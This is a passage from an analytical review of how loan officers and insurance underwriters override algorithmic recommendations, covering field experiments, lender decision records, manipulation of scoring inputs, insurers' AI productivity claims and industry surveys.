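An insurer still has reason to question some discounts given to win business. The car lender's underwriters also competed for customers, and their generosity just below the 125% line produced some of their worst loans. Costello and colleagues couldn't see how individual lenders were paid, so some of the extra risk may have done more for a salesperson's bonus than for the company's profit.

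One remedy is to train the model on profit, including future sales. This is harder than predicting repayment because developers need to estimate which customers would have bought anyway. Until they can, it makes sense to show the risk score separately and have the underwriter record any discount she gives for commercial reasons.

### Reasons that help people choose their overrides

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) studied how people can decide when to disagree with an algorithm, using a field experiment in which the two evaluated loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or didn't. Overall, the joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, though the benefit varied among the four combinations.

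The algorithm was already very accurate, and following it was usually sensible, as Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made them better at choosing when to disagree with it, though they did not disagree much more often.

Getting slightly better at choosing which recommendations to override can matter a good deal. Suppose an algorithm is right on 940 of 1,000 applications and evaluators override it 50 times. If 20 of those overrides are right, the share of correct decisions falls from 94% to 93%. If the evaluators see the algorithm's explanations and 35 of their 50 overrides are right, the share rises to 96%. An insurer that tracked only the override rate would see 5% both times and might conclude that the explanations were useless.

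The algorithm's reasons helped mainly by exposing what Wang and colleagues call "self-contradiction", when its rationale appears inconsistent. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing a shopkeeper's loan and give her steady income and clean repayment record as the main reasons. Both normally count in her favour, so the evaluator has good cause to look again. Without the reasons, the evaluator would see only the recommendation to refuse and could not tell from it whether the refusal made sense.

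An apparent contradiction gives the evaluator something specific to check. Similarly, an underwriter should look more closely if software rates a 1970 apartment building as low-risk and cites its original wiring as a reason. But an apparent contradiction doesn't prove that the algorithm is wrong. The shopkeeper's income might be steady because most of it comes from a single customer, and the algorithm might have picked up that pattern in past defaults.

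Wang and colleagues found that differences in how the evaluators and the algorithm judged applicants led to more disagreement but did not make the joint decisions more valuable. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse, according to Lu, so an insurer shouldn't simply tell its underwriters to be sceptical.

In Lu, a Type I error is approving someone who later defaults, and a Type II error is refusing someone who would have repaid. Costello and colleagues reverse the labels, so describing the mistakes in words is safer.

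Lu reports that collaboration reduced mistaken refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. This is a better result than a lower default rate alone, because a lender can lower its default rate by refusing almost everyone.

### More information, with an explanation

Lu and Zhang (2025) ran another field experiment, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*, with a large Asian microloan company to test how much information evaluators need to make use of an explanation. In some conditions, evaluators saw 12 familiar facts about each applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history. In others, they saw about 60 more, including online shopping, mobile phone use, purchases of alcohol and tobacco, and how often the applicant visited shopping malls or hospitals.

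W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates:

| Who evaluated the applications | Default rate |
| --- | --- |
| People, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with about 70 facts | 5.2% |
| People and AI with about 70 facts and explanations | 3.1% |

The AI accounted for most of the improvement, but people reduced defaults further. Out of 1,000 loans, 52 would default if the AI decided alone, and 31 would if people worked with it and saw its explanations. Whether 21 fewer defaults justify the evaluators' wages depends on the size of the loans, and microloans are small.

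Explanations helped much less when evaluators had only the 12 basic facts. Default rates were then about 2.5 percentage points lower than when people worked alone, which would still leave them well above the AI's 5.2% with the larger dataset. Lu and Zhang conclude that people made better decisions than the AI alone only when they had both extensive information and explanations.

This is a little surprising, because the AI also had the larger set of data. If evaluators had nothing to add and only counted the same facts twice, they should have made its decisions worse. Lu and Zhang found that the combination led people to rethink cases and connect newly visible facts with others that had been overlooked. For example, the AI relied heavily on online gaming to judge creditworthiness, which produced a gender bias when it decided alone, because men were more likely to play. The bias shrank when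 evaluators saw the AI's reasons and reconsidered.

Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, however, did best when they saw less of the AI's output. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A specialist who sees only a probability of 55% has little idea what the model might have got wrong, but a list of reasons can show her that the model relied too much on gaming, if she also has the facts that point the other way. An insurer could sensibly test a simplified score alongside a short list of reasons.

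In a summary of the microloan experiment for practitioners, Lu and Zhang recommend letting the machine decide borderline cases and having people re-examine cases whose features don't form a consistent pattern. The usual plan is instead to send people the files on which the model is least certain. Under Lu and Zhang's approach, the restaurant whose menu contradicted its application would need human review more than an ordinary risk close to the cut-off.

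Default rates count only loans that the company made, so part of the fall in defaults could come from refusing more people, although Lu and Zhang also report more accurate predictions. The two experiments on explanations provide less independent support than trials by unrelated teams would, because Lu and Zhang were involved in both, and both varied the amount of information and the availability of reasons. Reading 70 facts about every applicant also takes time, and an underwriter who already has a 60-page submission probably needs help finding the relevant pages more than extra data.

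### Human review that changes the price

*Second Opinions* examines loan pricing at LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which lets a person review the algorithm's decision. It compares borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and finds that those who went through human review received significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' rate changes also helped predict who would default, beyond the AI's own predictions.

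Higher payments can themselves push a borrower into default, which would make the reviewers seem better at spotting risk than they were. The study attributes the pattern mostly to reviewers identifying riskier borrowers. Even if that is right, reviewers could still have raised those borrowers' prices by too much. An insurer would also want to know how many good customers went elsewhere after seeing the higher price.

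### What an insurance trial would have to measure

An insurer could adapt much of the design of BancaMia's trial. It could randomly divide submissions among underwriters who see no recommendation, underwriters who see it from the start, and underwriters who record their own decision before seeing it. Results from the last group would show what underwriters decided before seeing the recommendation and whether their later changes were right, although deciding first may make them less willing to change their minds.

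For small standard policies, the trial also needs a group in which the software decides alone. BancaMia and Credit2B had no such group, but Lu and Zhang included one, which they needed to separate the evaluators' contribution from the AI's.

The insurer would have to randomise either files or people. An underwriter who works both with and without the engine may learn to predict its output, as BancaMia's committees apparently did. Giving whole teams different tools reduces this problem, but one unusually good team can distort the result. A single insurer may have only a few dozen teams, whereas Credit2B could randomise hundreds of companies. Pay and workload should stay the same in every group, since *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) links loan officers' contribution to their incentives and mental fatigue.

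Time would be the bigger obstacle. Paravisini and Schoar ran their trial for four months and tracked repayment for up to a year after each loan. Costello and colleagues had only two months of follow-up results. That is acceptable for short-term trade credit but would reveal almost nothing about liability insurance.

Even property insurance would require a large trial. Suppose 5% of policies have a serious claim each year, and better underwriting would reduce this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an insurer would need about 6,700 policies in each of two groups, or 13,400 total. Lexington wrote only about 6,000 policies from new submissions in 2024, so it would need more than two years of new business, plus another year to observe claims on the last policies. Comparing loss ratios would probably take even longer, because claim sizes vary so much.

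An insurer could learn some things before claims come in by having senior underwriters re-examine a random sample of files without knowing which group each came from. Their judgment is no substitute for claims, but it would expose obvious mistakes such as a missed inspection report. The sample should include declined submissions and those that nobody opened.

For each quote, the insurer should record the technical price, the price offered, the reason for any difference and whether the customer bought the policy. It should also count the time spent by everyone who handled the file, including senior underwriters who received referrals.

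## What decision records show about overrides

A company that already uses AI recommendations can study overrides without an experiment by comparing what the software advised with what its staff decided and how the cases turned out. Its decision records cover people working under their usual pay and workload, often over thousands of decisions. But nobody can see how an overridden case would have turned out if the person had followed the advice, so researchers have to estimate it.

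### A lender that brought people back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), by Chen, Cheng, Dou and Shao, studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang province, China. Loan officers made all its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and software made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the software's recommendation.

The company brought people back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the software could no longer offset high risk with higher rates. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information probably matters more. Neither reason means the software had assessed earlier customers badly.

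The software uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends rejection. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. She meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then makes her decision and writes down her reasons.

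The officers changed the software's recommendations substantially. Across 18,490 loans from 2024, they approved an average credit line of ¥161,846, compared with the recommended ¥126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and set a term of about 25 months instead of 17.

The software had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans that the officers approved. Privacy law stops the company from keeping data on rejected applications, so these records can't show the usual override rate, which is the share of the software's rejections that officers overturned. If the officers had also agreed with 1,400 rejections for every 1,000 loans they approved, that rate would be about 30%.

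### Working out what an officer contributed

Chen, Cheng and colleagues calculate an officer's contribution to each loan as follows:

contribution = (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

Suppose the AI recommends lending a shopkeeper ¥100,000 at 18%. The officer learns that the shopkeeper's daughter will help with repayments, and lends ¥150,000 at 15%. The shopkeeper repays the loan with interest after a year, and the lender earns ¥22,500, ignoring a small adjustment for the timing of payments.

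The calculation assumes that a borrower with a smaller credit line would have borrowed proportionately less. The shopkeeper would therefore have borrowed ¥100,000 on the AI's terms and paid ¥18,000 in interest. The officer added ¥4,500 in interest, or 3% of the amount lent. If she had cut the rate to 15% without increasing the loan, her contribution would have been −3%.

On average, the officers added profit equal to 0.2% of the amount lent, or about ¥200 on a ¥100,000 loan. Average profit per loan was ¥13,153, compared with an estimated ¥12,109 on the AI's terms. The company has to pay the officers out of that ¥1,044 difference, including for the time they spend on applicants they reject.

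Contributions varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. Officers raised the estimated profit on 57% of loans and lowered it on 43%. After the researchers capped extreme values, contributions still ranged from about −24% to about 11%.

Differences in loan size alone explained 37% of this variation. The officers' credit lines were about 27% larger on average, and a larger loan earns more interest if the borrower repays, so some of the average gain may have arisen because the software set credit lines too low for everyone. The company could perhaps have gained a good part of the benefit without holding any meetings, by setting the software to lend 27% more.

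### Problems with the estimate

The calculation also assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would have defaulted on the AI's. In a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu, who has studied Chinese loan officers, calls this the most troubling assumption. Because of it, the calculation misses the worst overrides, in which the officer causes the default by lending more than the borrower can repay.

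Suppose the shopkeeper repays only ¥120,000 of her ¥150,000 loan, so the lender loses ¥30,000. The calculation assumes that she would also have repaid only 80% of a ¥100,000 loan, for a loss of ¥20,000. The officer's contribution is therefore −¥10,000, or −6.7% of the amount lent. But if she would have repaid the smaller loan in full, the lender would have earned ¥18,000 on it, and the officer's decision actually cost ¥48,000, or 32%.

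Chen, Cheng and colleagues repeated their main tests without the borrowers who had paid at least ten days late, about 16% of the sample, and found broadly similar patterns. This is only partly reassuring, because the assumption matters most for the loans they excluded. Liu suggests estimating how the chance of late payment varies with a loan's size, rate and length, then using that estimate to predict the chance of late payment under the AI's terms.

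The problem may be modest at this lender, which eventually recovers nearly all the principal through visits, pressure on borrowers' relatives and lawsuits. An insurer can't ask the owner of a burned building to pay back the claim, so a similar calculation for insurance could be much less accurate.

The estimate may also give officers too much credit for lending more. When the AI recommends rejection, the researchers assume that the company would have lent to someone else at the previous month's average rate, but only the amount the AI suggested for the original applicant. If the AI suggested ¥40,000 and the officer lent ¥200,000, the comparison leaves out whatever the company could have earned by lending the other ¥160,000 elsewhere.

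Finally, the sample contains only loans that officers approved, so it omits cases where an officer refused a loan that the AI recommended. Such a refusal may save the company a lot of money if the officer has learned that a shopkeeper is about to lose her lease, but it may lose the company a good customer if the officer just dislikes the shopkeeper's manner. The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject loans the AI approves. Liu would like to see the rate. He thinks the omission matters little if officers reject fewer than 5% of the applications the AI approved, but calls for stronger caveats if they reject 20% to 30%.

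### Phone calls, favours and tired officers

Chen, Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some overrides did better than others. They used the officers' written reasons to identify soft information, and other records to identify personal ties, pressure and fatigue. The last column below compares the officers' contribution on loans with and without each feature, in percentage points of the amount lent.

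| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
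| Employee who took the application works in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer approved the loan around a holiday | 5% | −0.39 |

On a ¥100,000 loan, information about family support was associated with about ¥460 more profit, and a home province shared by officer and borrower with about ¥1,000 less. The home-province result is fairly convincing because the company assigns applications at random, so officers can't choose borrowers from their own province. Referrals were associated with slightly better decisions, even though they also depend on personal connections. An acquaintance who vouches for a borrower gives the officer information, whereas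 a shared home province may mostly make her more generous.

The gains from soft information may look larger than they are. The comments come only from approved loans, so they mostly record good news. As Liu points out, officers may approve a doubtful applicant only when they think they know something in his favour, and the data leave out applicants they turned down despite good news.

The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker. Chen, Cheng and colleagues reason that the AI is especially good with borrowers who have several loans, so an officer who changes its advice as much as usual in these cases must distrust it. One officer did say that he and his colleagues, with more than ten years of experience, had better judgement than the model. But officers could trust the AI and still be bad at judging borrowers with several loans, or they could lower the interest rate because another lender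 was competing for the customer.

Asking for documents that the AI has already processed is an even more doubtful sign of aversion, since an underwriter who rightly opens the inspection report to check the wiring does the same thing. The effect also shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers considered all the features together.

The effects of fatigue were small. Officers did a little worse from 10 to 11 in the morning and from 4 to 5 in the afternoon, when they approved the most loans. The twelve features, the month, the industry and the individual officer together explained only about 3% of the variation in contributions, so a manager who knew all of them still couldn't reliably predict whether an officer's changes to a loan would help.

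### When the lender began to reward loan quality

Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, who tended to focus on how many loans they approved. It then began to give equal weight to the number of approvals and to the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. Some of the differences in contribution changed considerably:

| Feature of the loan | January to June | July to December |
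| --- | --- | --- |
| Family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Same home province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Employee in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Behind on approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Peak hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

The improvements make sense because an officer who expects to answer for defaults has more reason to find out whether a shopkeeper's daughter would really help with repayments. The officer also has less reason to do a favour for someone from her own home province.

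But the number of approvals still made up half of her evaluation, and the company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Careful decisions take more effort, so officers who were busy or behind probably found it harder to meet both targets. Chen, Cheng and colleagues also conclude that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on loan quality, possibly because people trust their own judgment more when they expect to be blamed for a mistake.

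Another possible reason is that the lender rewarded officers for a low default rate rather than profit. An officer could protect her default rate by lending an indebted shopkeeper less than the AI recommended. If the shopkeeper would have repaid the larger loan, the lender earns less interest and the officer's measured contribution falls, even though she did what the lender asked.

The bonus may not explain all these changes. Loan officers had shared an executive with the department that looks for borrowers, but the company separated the two groups around the same time. The researchers also excluded loans with outstanding balances that weren't yet due, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year. The sample contains 11,375 loans from the first half and 7,115 from the second.

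There is stronger evidence that paying only for volume does harm. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers by how much they lent. These officers made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%, although the borrowers looked no worse on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked unfavourable soft information. The bank's model for predicting defaults also stopped working, presumably because an approval no longer meant that an officer had found nothing wrong.

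An insurer would find it harder to copy the Chinese lender's bonus, because twelve months of claims are weak evidence of how well an underwriter chose her risks.

### Bank managers who change a credit rating

*Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined overrides at a large American bank, where a scorecard gives each business borrower a risk rating from 1 to 15. A manager then reviews the rating and may change it. The data cover 37,449 ratings of 4,414 customers between 2010 and 2018.

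When these managers changed a rating, they usually moved it towards higher risk, whereas the Chinese officers were more generous than their software. Of the loans that the scorecard rated 9, managers left 7,671 unchanged, moved 3,133 up to 10 or 11 and moved 1,304 down to 8 or 7. Harding and Vasconcelos attribute the caution to the managers' incentives. The bank judges managers on how much risk it takes, while separate loan officers find the customers and are judged on the number of deals. The direction of overrides may therefore depend on people's jobs as much as on the software's mistakes.

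A machine-learning model reproduced almost 96% of the managers' final ratings. Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the bank could produce very similar ratings faster and more cheaply without managers. They did not test whether the managers' changes were right, partly because the data contain only 359 defaults. The average customer appears more than eight times in the data, so the model's match with the managers' ratings may partly come from having been trained on the same companies.

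The result is still useful, because an override that a model can predict probably follows a pattern. If managers regularly raise the risk rating of construction firms, for example, the bank can check that habit against past loans and add it to the scorecard if it proves correct. The bank would then need managers mainly to consider information that isn't in the data.

The managers also became more predictable. A model trained on each year's ratings reproduced 91.2% of them in 2010 and 96.4% in 2018. Harding and Vasconcelos can't tell whether the scorecard improved or the managers stopped questioning it.

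Their data also leave out changes that managers can make to the borrower's balance sheet information before the scorecard runs, such as substituting the bank's own valuation of a property. If a manager raises the valuation and then accepts the better rating that results, the records show no override.

### Getting the recommendation one wants

Some loan officers have used their influence over ratings to get weak loans approved. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications. Officers whose pay depended on volume manipulated the ratings, even though these used only hard information, such as income, which should have left little room for judgment. An earlier version of the paper describes how officers ran the same application through the scoring system several times to move it over the cut-off.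 Loans that needed extra attempts were more likely to default.

A second reviewer may catch some of this. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) found that loan officers proposed inflated ratings for small businesses when someone else had to approve them. The credit officers who approved the ratings expected the inflation and partly reversed it, so their corrections don't necessarily mean they disagreed with the loan officer about the borrower. If they marked down everyone's ratings to the same degree, an honest loan officer's customers would end up with ratings that were too low.

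Insurance underwriters describe similar behaviour with pricing tools. *To Manage the Cycle Effectively, Focus on Underwriters’ Behavior* (Buckle and Carolin, 2024) draws on interviews with people who underwrite engineering and construction risks. An underwriting manager at a reinsurer said that under pressure to write business, "you will kind of game the tool". Other interviewees in Asia and the Americas also said that underwriters had adjusted the tools to get the answers they wanted.

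Suppose the technical price for insuring a construction project is $100,000, and the insurer requires special approval for any lower price. A competitor offers $90,000. The underwriter wants to match the offer, so she enters a more favourable assessment of the site's fire protection, which lowers the technical price to $88,000. She can now sell the policy for $90,000 without approval.

The insurer's records show that the underwriter charged 2% more than the technical price. They also imply that claims will take up about 59% of the premium, whereas the original assessment implied 67%. If she had asked for a discount, the insurer would have known how much it was giving up. A strict rule on discounts can therefore make the records less accurate, especially if the insurer also presses underwriters to meet premium targets.

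Buckle and Carolin found a possible sign of this in one engineering and construction portfolio. The ratio of actual to technical prices followed the market down until the ratio approached 100%, then stopped following the market. They acknowledge that underwriters may have adjusted the technical prices, or may have turned down underpriced risks, as the insurer wanted. Buckle and Carolin run a consultancy that advises insurers on underwriting, and their interviews can't establish how common manipulation is. But their account fits the lending evidence, and no override log would reveal the behaviour they describe.

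### What a low override rate can mean

If underwriters override only 2% of recommendations, they may have read the files and agreed with almost all the advice. They may also have accepted the advice without reading the files, or changed the inputs until the software recommended what they wanted. An insurer needs an audit to find out which happened.

A low override rate can accompany better decisions. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues found that loan officers made only modest changes when they started from an algorithm's lending decision. The gap between how much local and nonlocal borrowers could borrow against their collateral narrowed substantially, and differences in default did not worsen. Giving officers only an advisory credit score had no visible effect on bias. The officers at the Zhejiang lender changed far more and, by the researchers' estimate, also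 improved results slightly. Costello and colleagues likewise found that larger departures from a model's advice were associated with fewer late payments in trade credit.

The software's error rate helps somewhat in interpreting the override figure. If the software is wrong in 60 of 1,000 files and underwriters override it in 20, they accept at least 40 wrong recommendations, even if every override is right. But the error rate can also mislead if underwriters have changed the inputs, because sound software will give bad recommendations on false data.

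Claims data could eventually show whether overrides improve underwriting results, but none of the insurers, vendors or consultants cited so far compares the loss ratios of policies where underwriters followed the recommendation with those where they overrode it. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because underwriters probably override the software most often on unusual risks. If policies with overrides had a loss ratio of 70% and the rest had 60%, the overrides might have been mistakes, or they might have kept the loss ratio on a difficult group of policies from reaching 80%.

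## What insurers and underwriters report about speed, quality and skill

Insurers publish many figures about their AI tools, but most measure speed and volume. In surveys, underwriters also report whether their decisions have improved and whether they fear that the next generation won't learn the job. These answers are opinions, often collected by companies that sell software, but some are still informative.

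### What AIG, Hiscox and Zurich claim

AIG has given the most detail. In 2025 it launched Underwriting by AIG Assist, a tool that helps underwriters review submissions, and has since begun to deploy the tool in eight lines of business. In May 2026 Peter Zaffino, then chief executive, said that with the tool, underwriters in Lexington's middle-market property business quoted 30% more submissions, took 55% less time to quote and increased "binding of submissions" by about 40%, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *American International Group Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

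Zaffino gave no starting values for these percentages, so a 55% cut could mean nine days instead of 20, or less than two hours instead of four. The nearest thing to a baseline is in Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG*, which cites AIG's investor materials for the claim that manually reviewing a complex commercial submission can take three to four weeks. A middle-market property submission is probably simpler, and much of that time may be spent waiting.

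The 40% is also ambiguous. It may be the increase in the number of policies sold. Suppose underwriters used to quote 100 submissions and sell 20 policies, and now quote 130 and sell 28. Customers would then accept 21.5% of quotes instead of 20%, so nearly all the growth would come from quoting more. But Zaffino may have meant that the share of submissions that became policies rose by 40%. Lexington's submissions grew by 26% in a year, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *AIG’s GenAI Deployment Sees Outcomes ‘Beyond Expectations’* (2026). If the middle-market business's submissions grew as much, it would now sell about 76% more policies.

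The tool may not have caused all of either increase. AIG had picked this business for growth, so it may also have accepted a wider range of risks or offered lower prices. To separate these causes, AIG would need to compare teams that had the tool with similar teams that didn't.

Zaffino said that the portfolio had one of the best combined ratios in AIG's property business worldwide. The combined ratio is claims and expenses divided by premiums, so anything below 100% is an underwriting profit. But he didn't compare the ratio before and after the tool arrived, so the portfolio may have been just as good without it. The only test of accuracy he mentioned concerned claims. Anthropic, whose Claude models AIG uses, had Claude and a professional adjuster each judge which of 100 claims were fraudulent. They agreed on 88, but that doesn't show who was right about the other 12.

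AIG's overall results can't show whether the tool improved the choice of risks either. AIG (2026) reported a loss ratio of 57.3% for the second quarter of 2026, excluding catastrophes and revised estimates for older claims, compared with 57.4% a year earlier. In North American commercial insurance, the same ratio rose by 0.3 points. AIG's finance chief attributed this to a changing mix of business and pressure on prices, according to VectorShift's *Management Commentary* (2026). AIG was also deliberately shrinking parts of Lexington's property business at the time. If the tool had lowered the loss ratio in one part of Lexington by a point or two, the change would not have been visible in these figures.

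AIG's gains so far seem to come mainly from software that reads and sorts submissions. Zaffino said that AI agents would "eventually recommend underwriting observations", and AIG is testing a version with separate agents that check guidelines and compare prices with targets. Its 2025 results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when underwriters follow AI recommendations.

AIG wants Lexington to reach 500,000 submissions by 2030, Insurance Journal reported. With its 2024 staff, each underwriter would handle about two thirds more submissions than in that year. The popular and more ambitious line about turning one underwriter into five comes from Alex Karp, the head of AIG's supplier Palantir, and is not a result. According to Carrier Management, he said the right question was whether AI could make one human perform like five.

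Hiscox makes similar but vaguer claims. Its US head of underwriting transformation told Davis that AI shows underwriters far more data about each risk, speeds up quotes and lowers servicing costs without extra staff. More data should help underwriters spot hazards such as old wiring, but only an audit of files or later claims could show that it does. Zurich reports a 78% cut in processing time in the UK, which is also a claim about speed.

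### How faster quoting can reduce profit

Suppose an insurer quotes 1,000 submissions a year and sells 200 policies at $10,000 each. It then buys a tool that increases quotes by 30% and policies sold by 40%, matching AIG's percentages. The original 200 policies still have a loss ratio of 60%, but the extra 80 have a loss ratio of 85%. The tool also cuts expenses from 30% of premiums to 28%.

| | Before | After |
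| --- | --- | --- |
| Submissions quoted | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Policies sold | 200 | 280 |
| Premiums | $2,000,000 | $2,800,000 |
| Claims | $1,200,000 | $1,880,000 |
| Expenses | $600,000 | $784,000 |
| Underwriting profit | $200,000 | $136,000 |
| Loss ratio | 60% | 67% |
| Combined ratio | 90% | 95% |

The insurer quotes faster, sells more and spends less per dollar of premium, but its profit falls by about a third. If these are liability policies, premiums will grow this year, while most of the extra claims will come several years later.

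The extra policies may well be worse, because an underwriter with too little time probably skipped the least promising submissions and now quotes those too. A fast quote may also win most often when competitors are still waiting for an inspection report. But speed can attract good business too, since a broker with a simple, clean account may take the first acceptable offer.

An insurer's profit can rise even when its loss ratio does. In this example, the insurer earns more than before as long as the extra policies have a loss ratio below 77%. At 70%, its overall loss ratio would rise to about 63% and its profit to $256,000. An insurer therefore needs to know the loss ratio on the extra policies, which is hard to work out because nobody records which policies the insurer would have missed without the tool.

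### What underwriters say about their decisions

The most direct survey evidence on quality comes from hyperexponential, a company that sells underwriting software. It commissioned the research firm Coleman Parkes to question 350 chief underwriting officers, heads of underwriting, and senior and lead underwriters in Britain and the United States in June 2026. They all worked in commercial and specialty insurance. hyperexponential's *Underwriting edge report 2026* (2026) gives their answers on where AI had delivered the most meaningful value:

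| Most meaningful value from AI | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Saving time on manual administration | 51% |
| Automating steps in the workflow | 25% |
| Improving the quality of decisions | 21% |
| No value delivered | 3% |

In *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions*, Rosanes reports these figures as shares of the underwriters who use AI and warns readers that hyperexponential has a commercial interest in the findings.

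The share of respondents who think AI has improved their decisions could be well above the 21% reported in hyperexponential's press release, *Underwriters say losing senior judgment is their biggest fear* (2026), and repeated by Rosanes. The four answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one. An underwriter who thought AI had saved her a day a week and made her decisions slightly better would have chosen administration.

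Their impressions could also be wrong in either direction. In the experiment with loan specialists, most of those who had done best with a simple yes-or-no signal chose something else to keep using. Underwriters have even less evidence to judge by, because some claims take years to arrive.

The survey is more useful on how much time there is to save. Respondents said that manual administration, re-keying data and finding their way around systems take up 17% of an average week, or nearly seven hours out of 40. They would like to cut that to 8%. If AI removed all 17% and underwriters spent the time on more files, they could handle about a fifth more. A larger gain would also require faster reading and analysis. But respondents classed 49% of their week as manual work under a broader heading, so the possible saving depends a good deal on which tasks are counted.

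Senior managers were more enthusiastic about AI than the people doing the underwriting. Among chief underwriting officers, 29% said AI felt fully integrated into their workflow, compared with 12% of senior and lead underwriters. Perhaps managers see the budget and the plan, while underwriters deal with the software's gaps. Whatever the reason, an executive's account of a deployment may be more favorable than an underwriter's.

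The questions about what underwriters want deserve more suspicion. When hyperexponential made respondents choose, 70% preferred pricing that shows similar past risks and the model's logic to pricing that is only faster. The company sells pricing software, and few underwriters would tell a pollster that they want less context. A more interesting result is that 38% said pressure to bind quickly hurts their decisions. A tool that halves the time to quote could relieve that pressure, but the pressure could also persist if brokers come to expect faster quotes.

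### Other surveys of insurers

AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, surveyed about 150 insurers and managing agents in November 2025. They reported much smaller gains than AIG. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that 63% saw a small improvement in staff productivity and satisfaction, and only 11% a significant one. For efficiency, including expenses, the figures were 49% and 10%. These answers cover the whole company, so a large gain in one underwriting team might not show up in them.

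Only 13% of respondents were very confident that their organisation could accurately measure the return on its AI, even though they were answering the agency that rates it. This weakens their other answers, since many must have been guessing at the size of their improvement.

Reuters and the information company Verisk surveyed 130 insurance professionals. According to Verisk, 70% had put AI into full production for underwriting, and most reported measurable gains. In AM Best's survey, by contrast, only about one in five said their use of AI was at an advanced stage. Both results can be true, because a company that uses AI to extract data from forms has one tool in production but may be far from an advanced stage. Verisk sells an underwriting assistant, so it benefits if insurers think their competitors are ahead.

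*Moving Beyond the Pilot*, Reuters Events' page advertising the survey, reports that 85% of firms with formal governance frameworks see results, compared with 36% of those without, and calls this "the governance multiplier". A simpler explanation is that firms write formal rules once a tool works well enough to keep, and have little reason to do so for a small, disappointing pilot.

Capgemini, a consulting firm, asked underwriters whether they accept the software's advice, which neither of the other two surveys did. In its *World Property and Casualty Insurance Report 2024*, 43% of underwriters said they trusted and regularly accepted automated recommendations from predictive tools. Those tools predate most of the language-model assistants that insurers now use, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. It also combines trust with acceptance, though an underwriter can have one without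 the other.

Larzelere (2021), in *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters*, surveyed 46 casualty underwriters, 28 of whom said their work involved predictive models. They often followed a model's result even though they disagreed with it, which frustrated them. Larzelere had felt the same frustration, because his own employer had made him follow a model and had an appeal process that he considered futile.

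An underwriter may appear to over-rely on the model when she has spotted what she thinks is an error but the insurer's rules stop her from acting on it. Training her to be more sceptical would only frustrate her more. The insurer would have to give her the authority to override the model, or stop counting her as a check on it.

Larzelere says openly that he recruited his respondents from his own contacts and resented having a model replace his judgment, so his thesis can't establish how common the problem is. It suggests that an insurer should ask its underwriters why they accept recommendations before treating a high acceptance rate as a sign of trust.

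### Why a six-point gap doesn't show cause

In the best-known financial comparison, the broker and consultancy WTW surveyed senior executives at 59 property and casualty insurers in the United States and Canada (Musselwhite, 2026, *Insurers using advanced analytics and AI deliver stronger results*). Insurers with more sophisticated analytics had combined ratios six percentage points lower between 2022 and 2024, and their premiums grew three points faster. On $1 billion of premiums, six points would be worth $60 million a year.

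WTW's *Advanced analytics* (2026) defines analytics broadly, including machine learning, simulation and data engineering used in underwriting, pricing, claims, distribution or catastrophe modelling. It classes insurers that use these techniques widely as Leaders and the rest as Learners. An insurer could therefore be a Leader because of its pricing and claims models, even if its underwriters never saw an AI recommendation.

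Leaders are also larger than Learners, which affects profit because large insurers spread their fixed costs over more premiums. A small insurer might have $10 million of fixed costs on $100 million of premiums, while a large one has $50 million on $1 billion. The large one's combined ratio would then be five points lower even if both chose equally good risks.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that insurers focused on personal lines, such as car and home insurance, used more analytics than specialty insurers. Results in these markets can move in different directions in the same year, so the gap in results between heavier and lighter users of analytics could be larger or smaller than the true effect of analytics.

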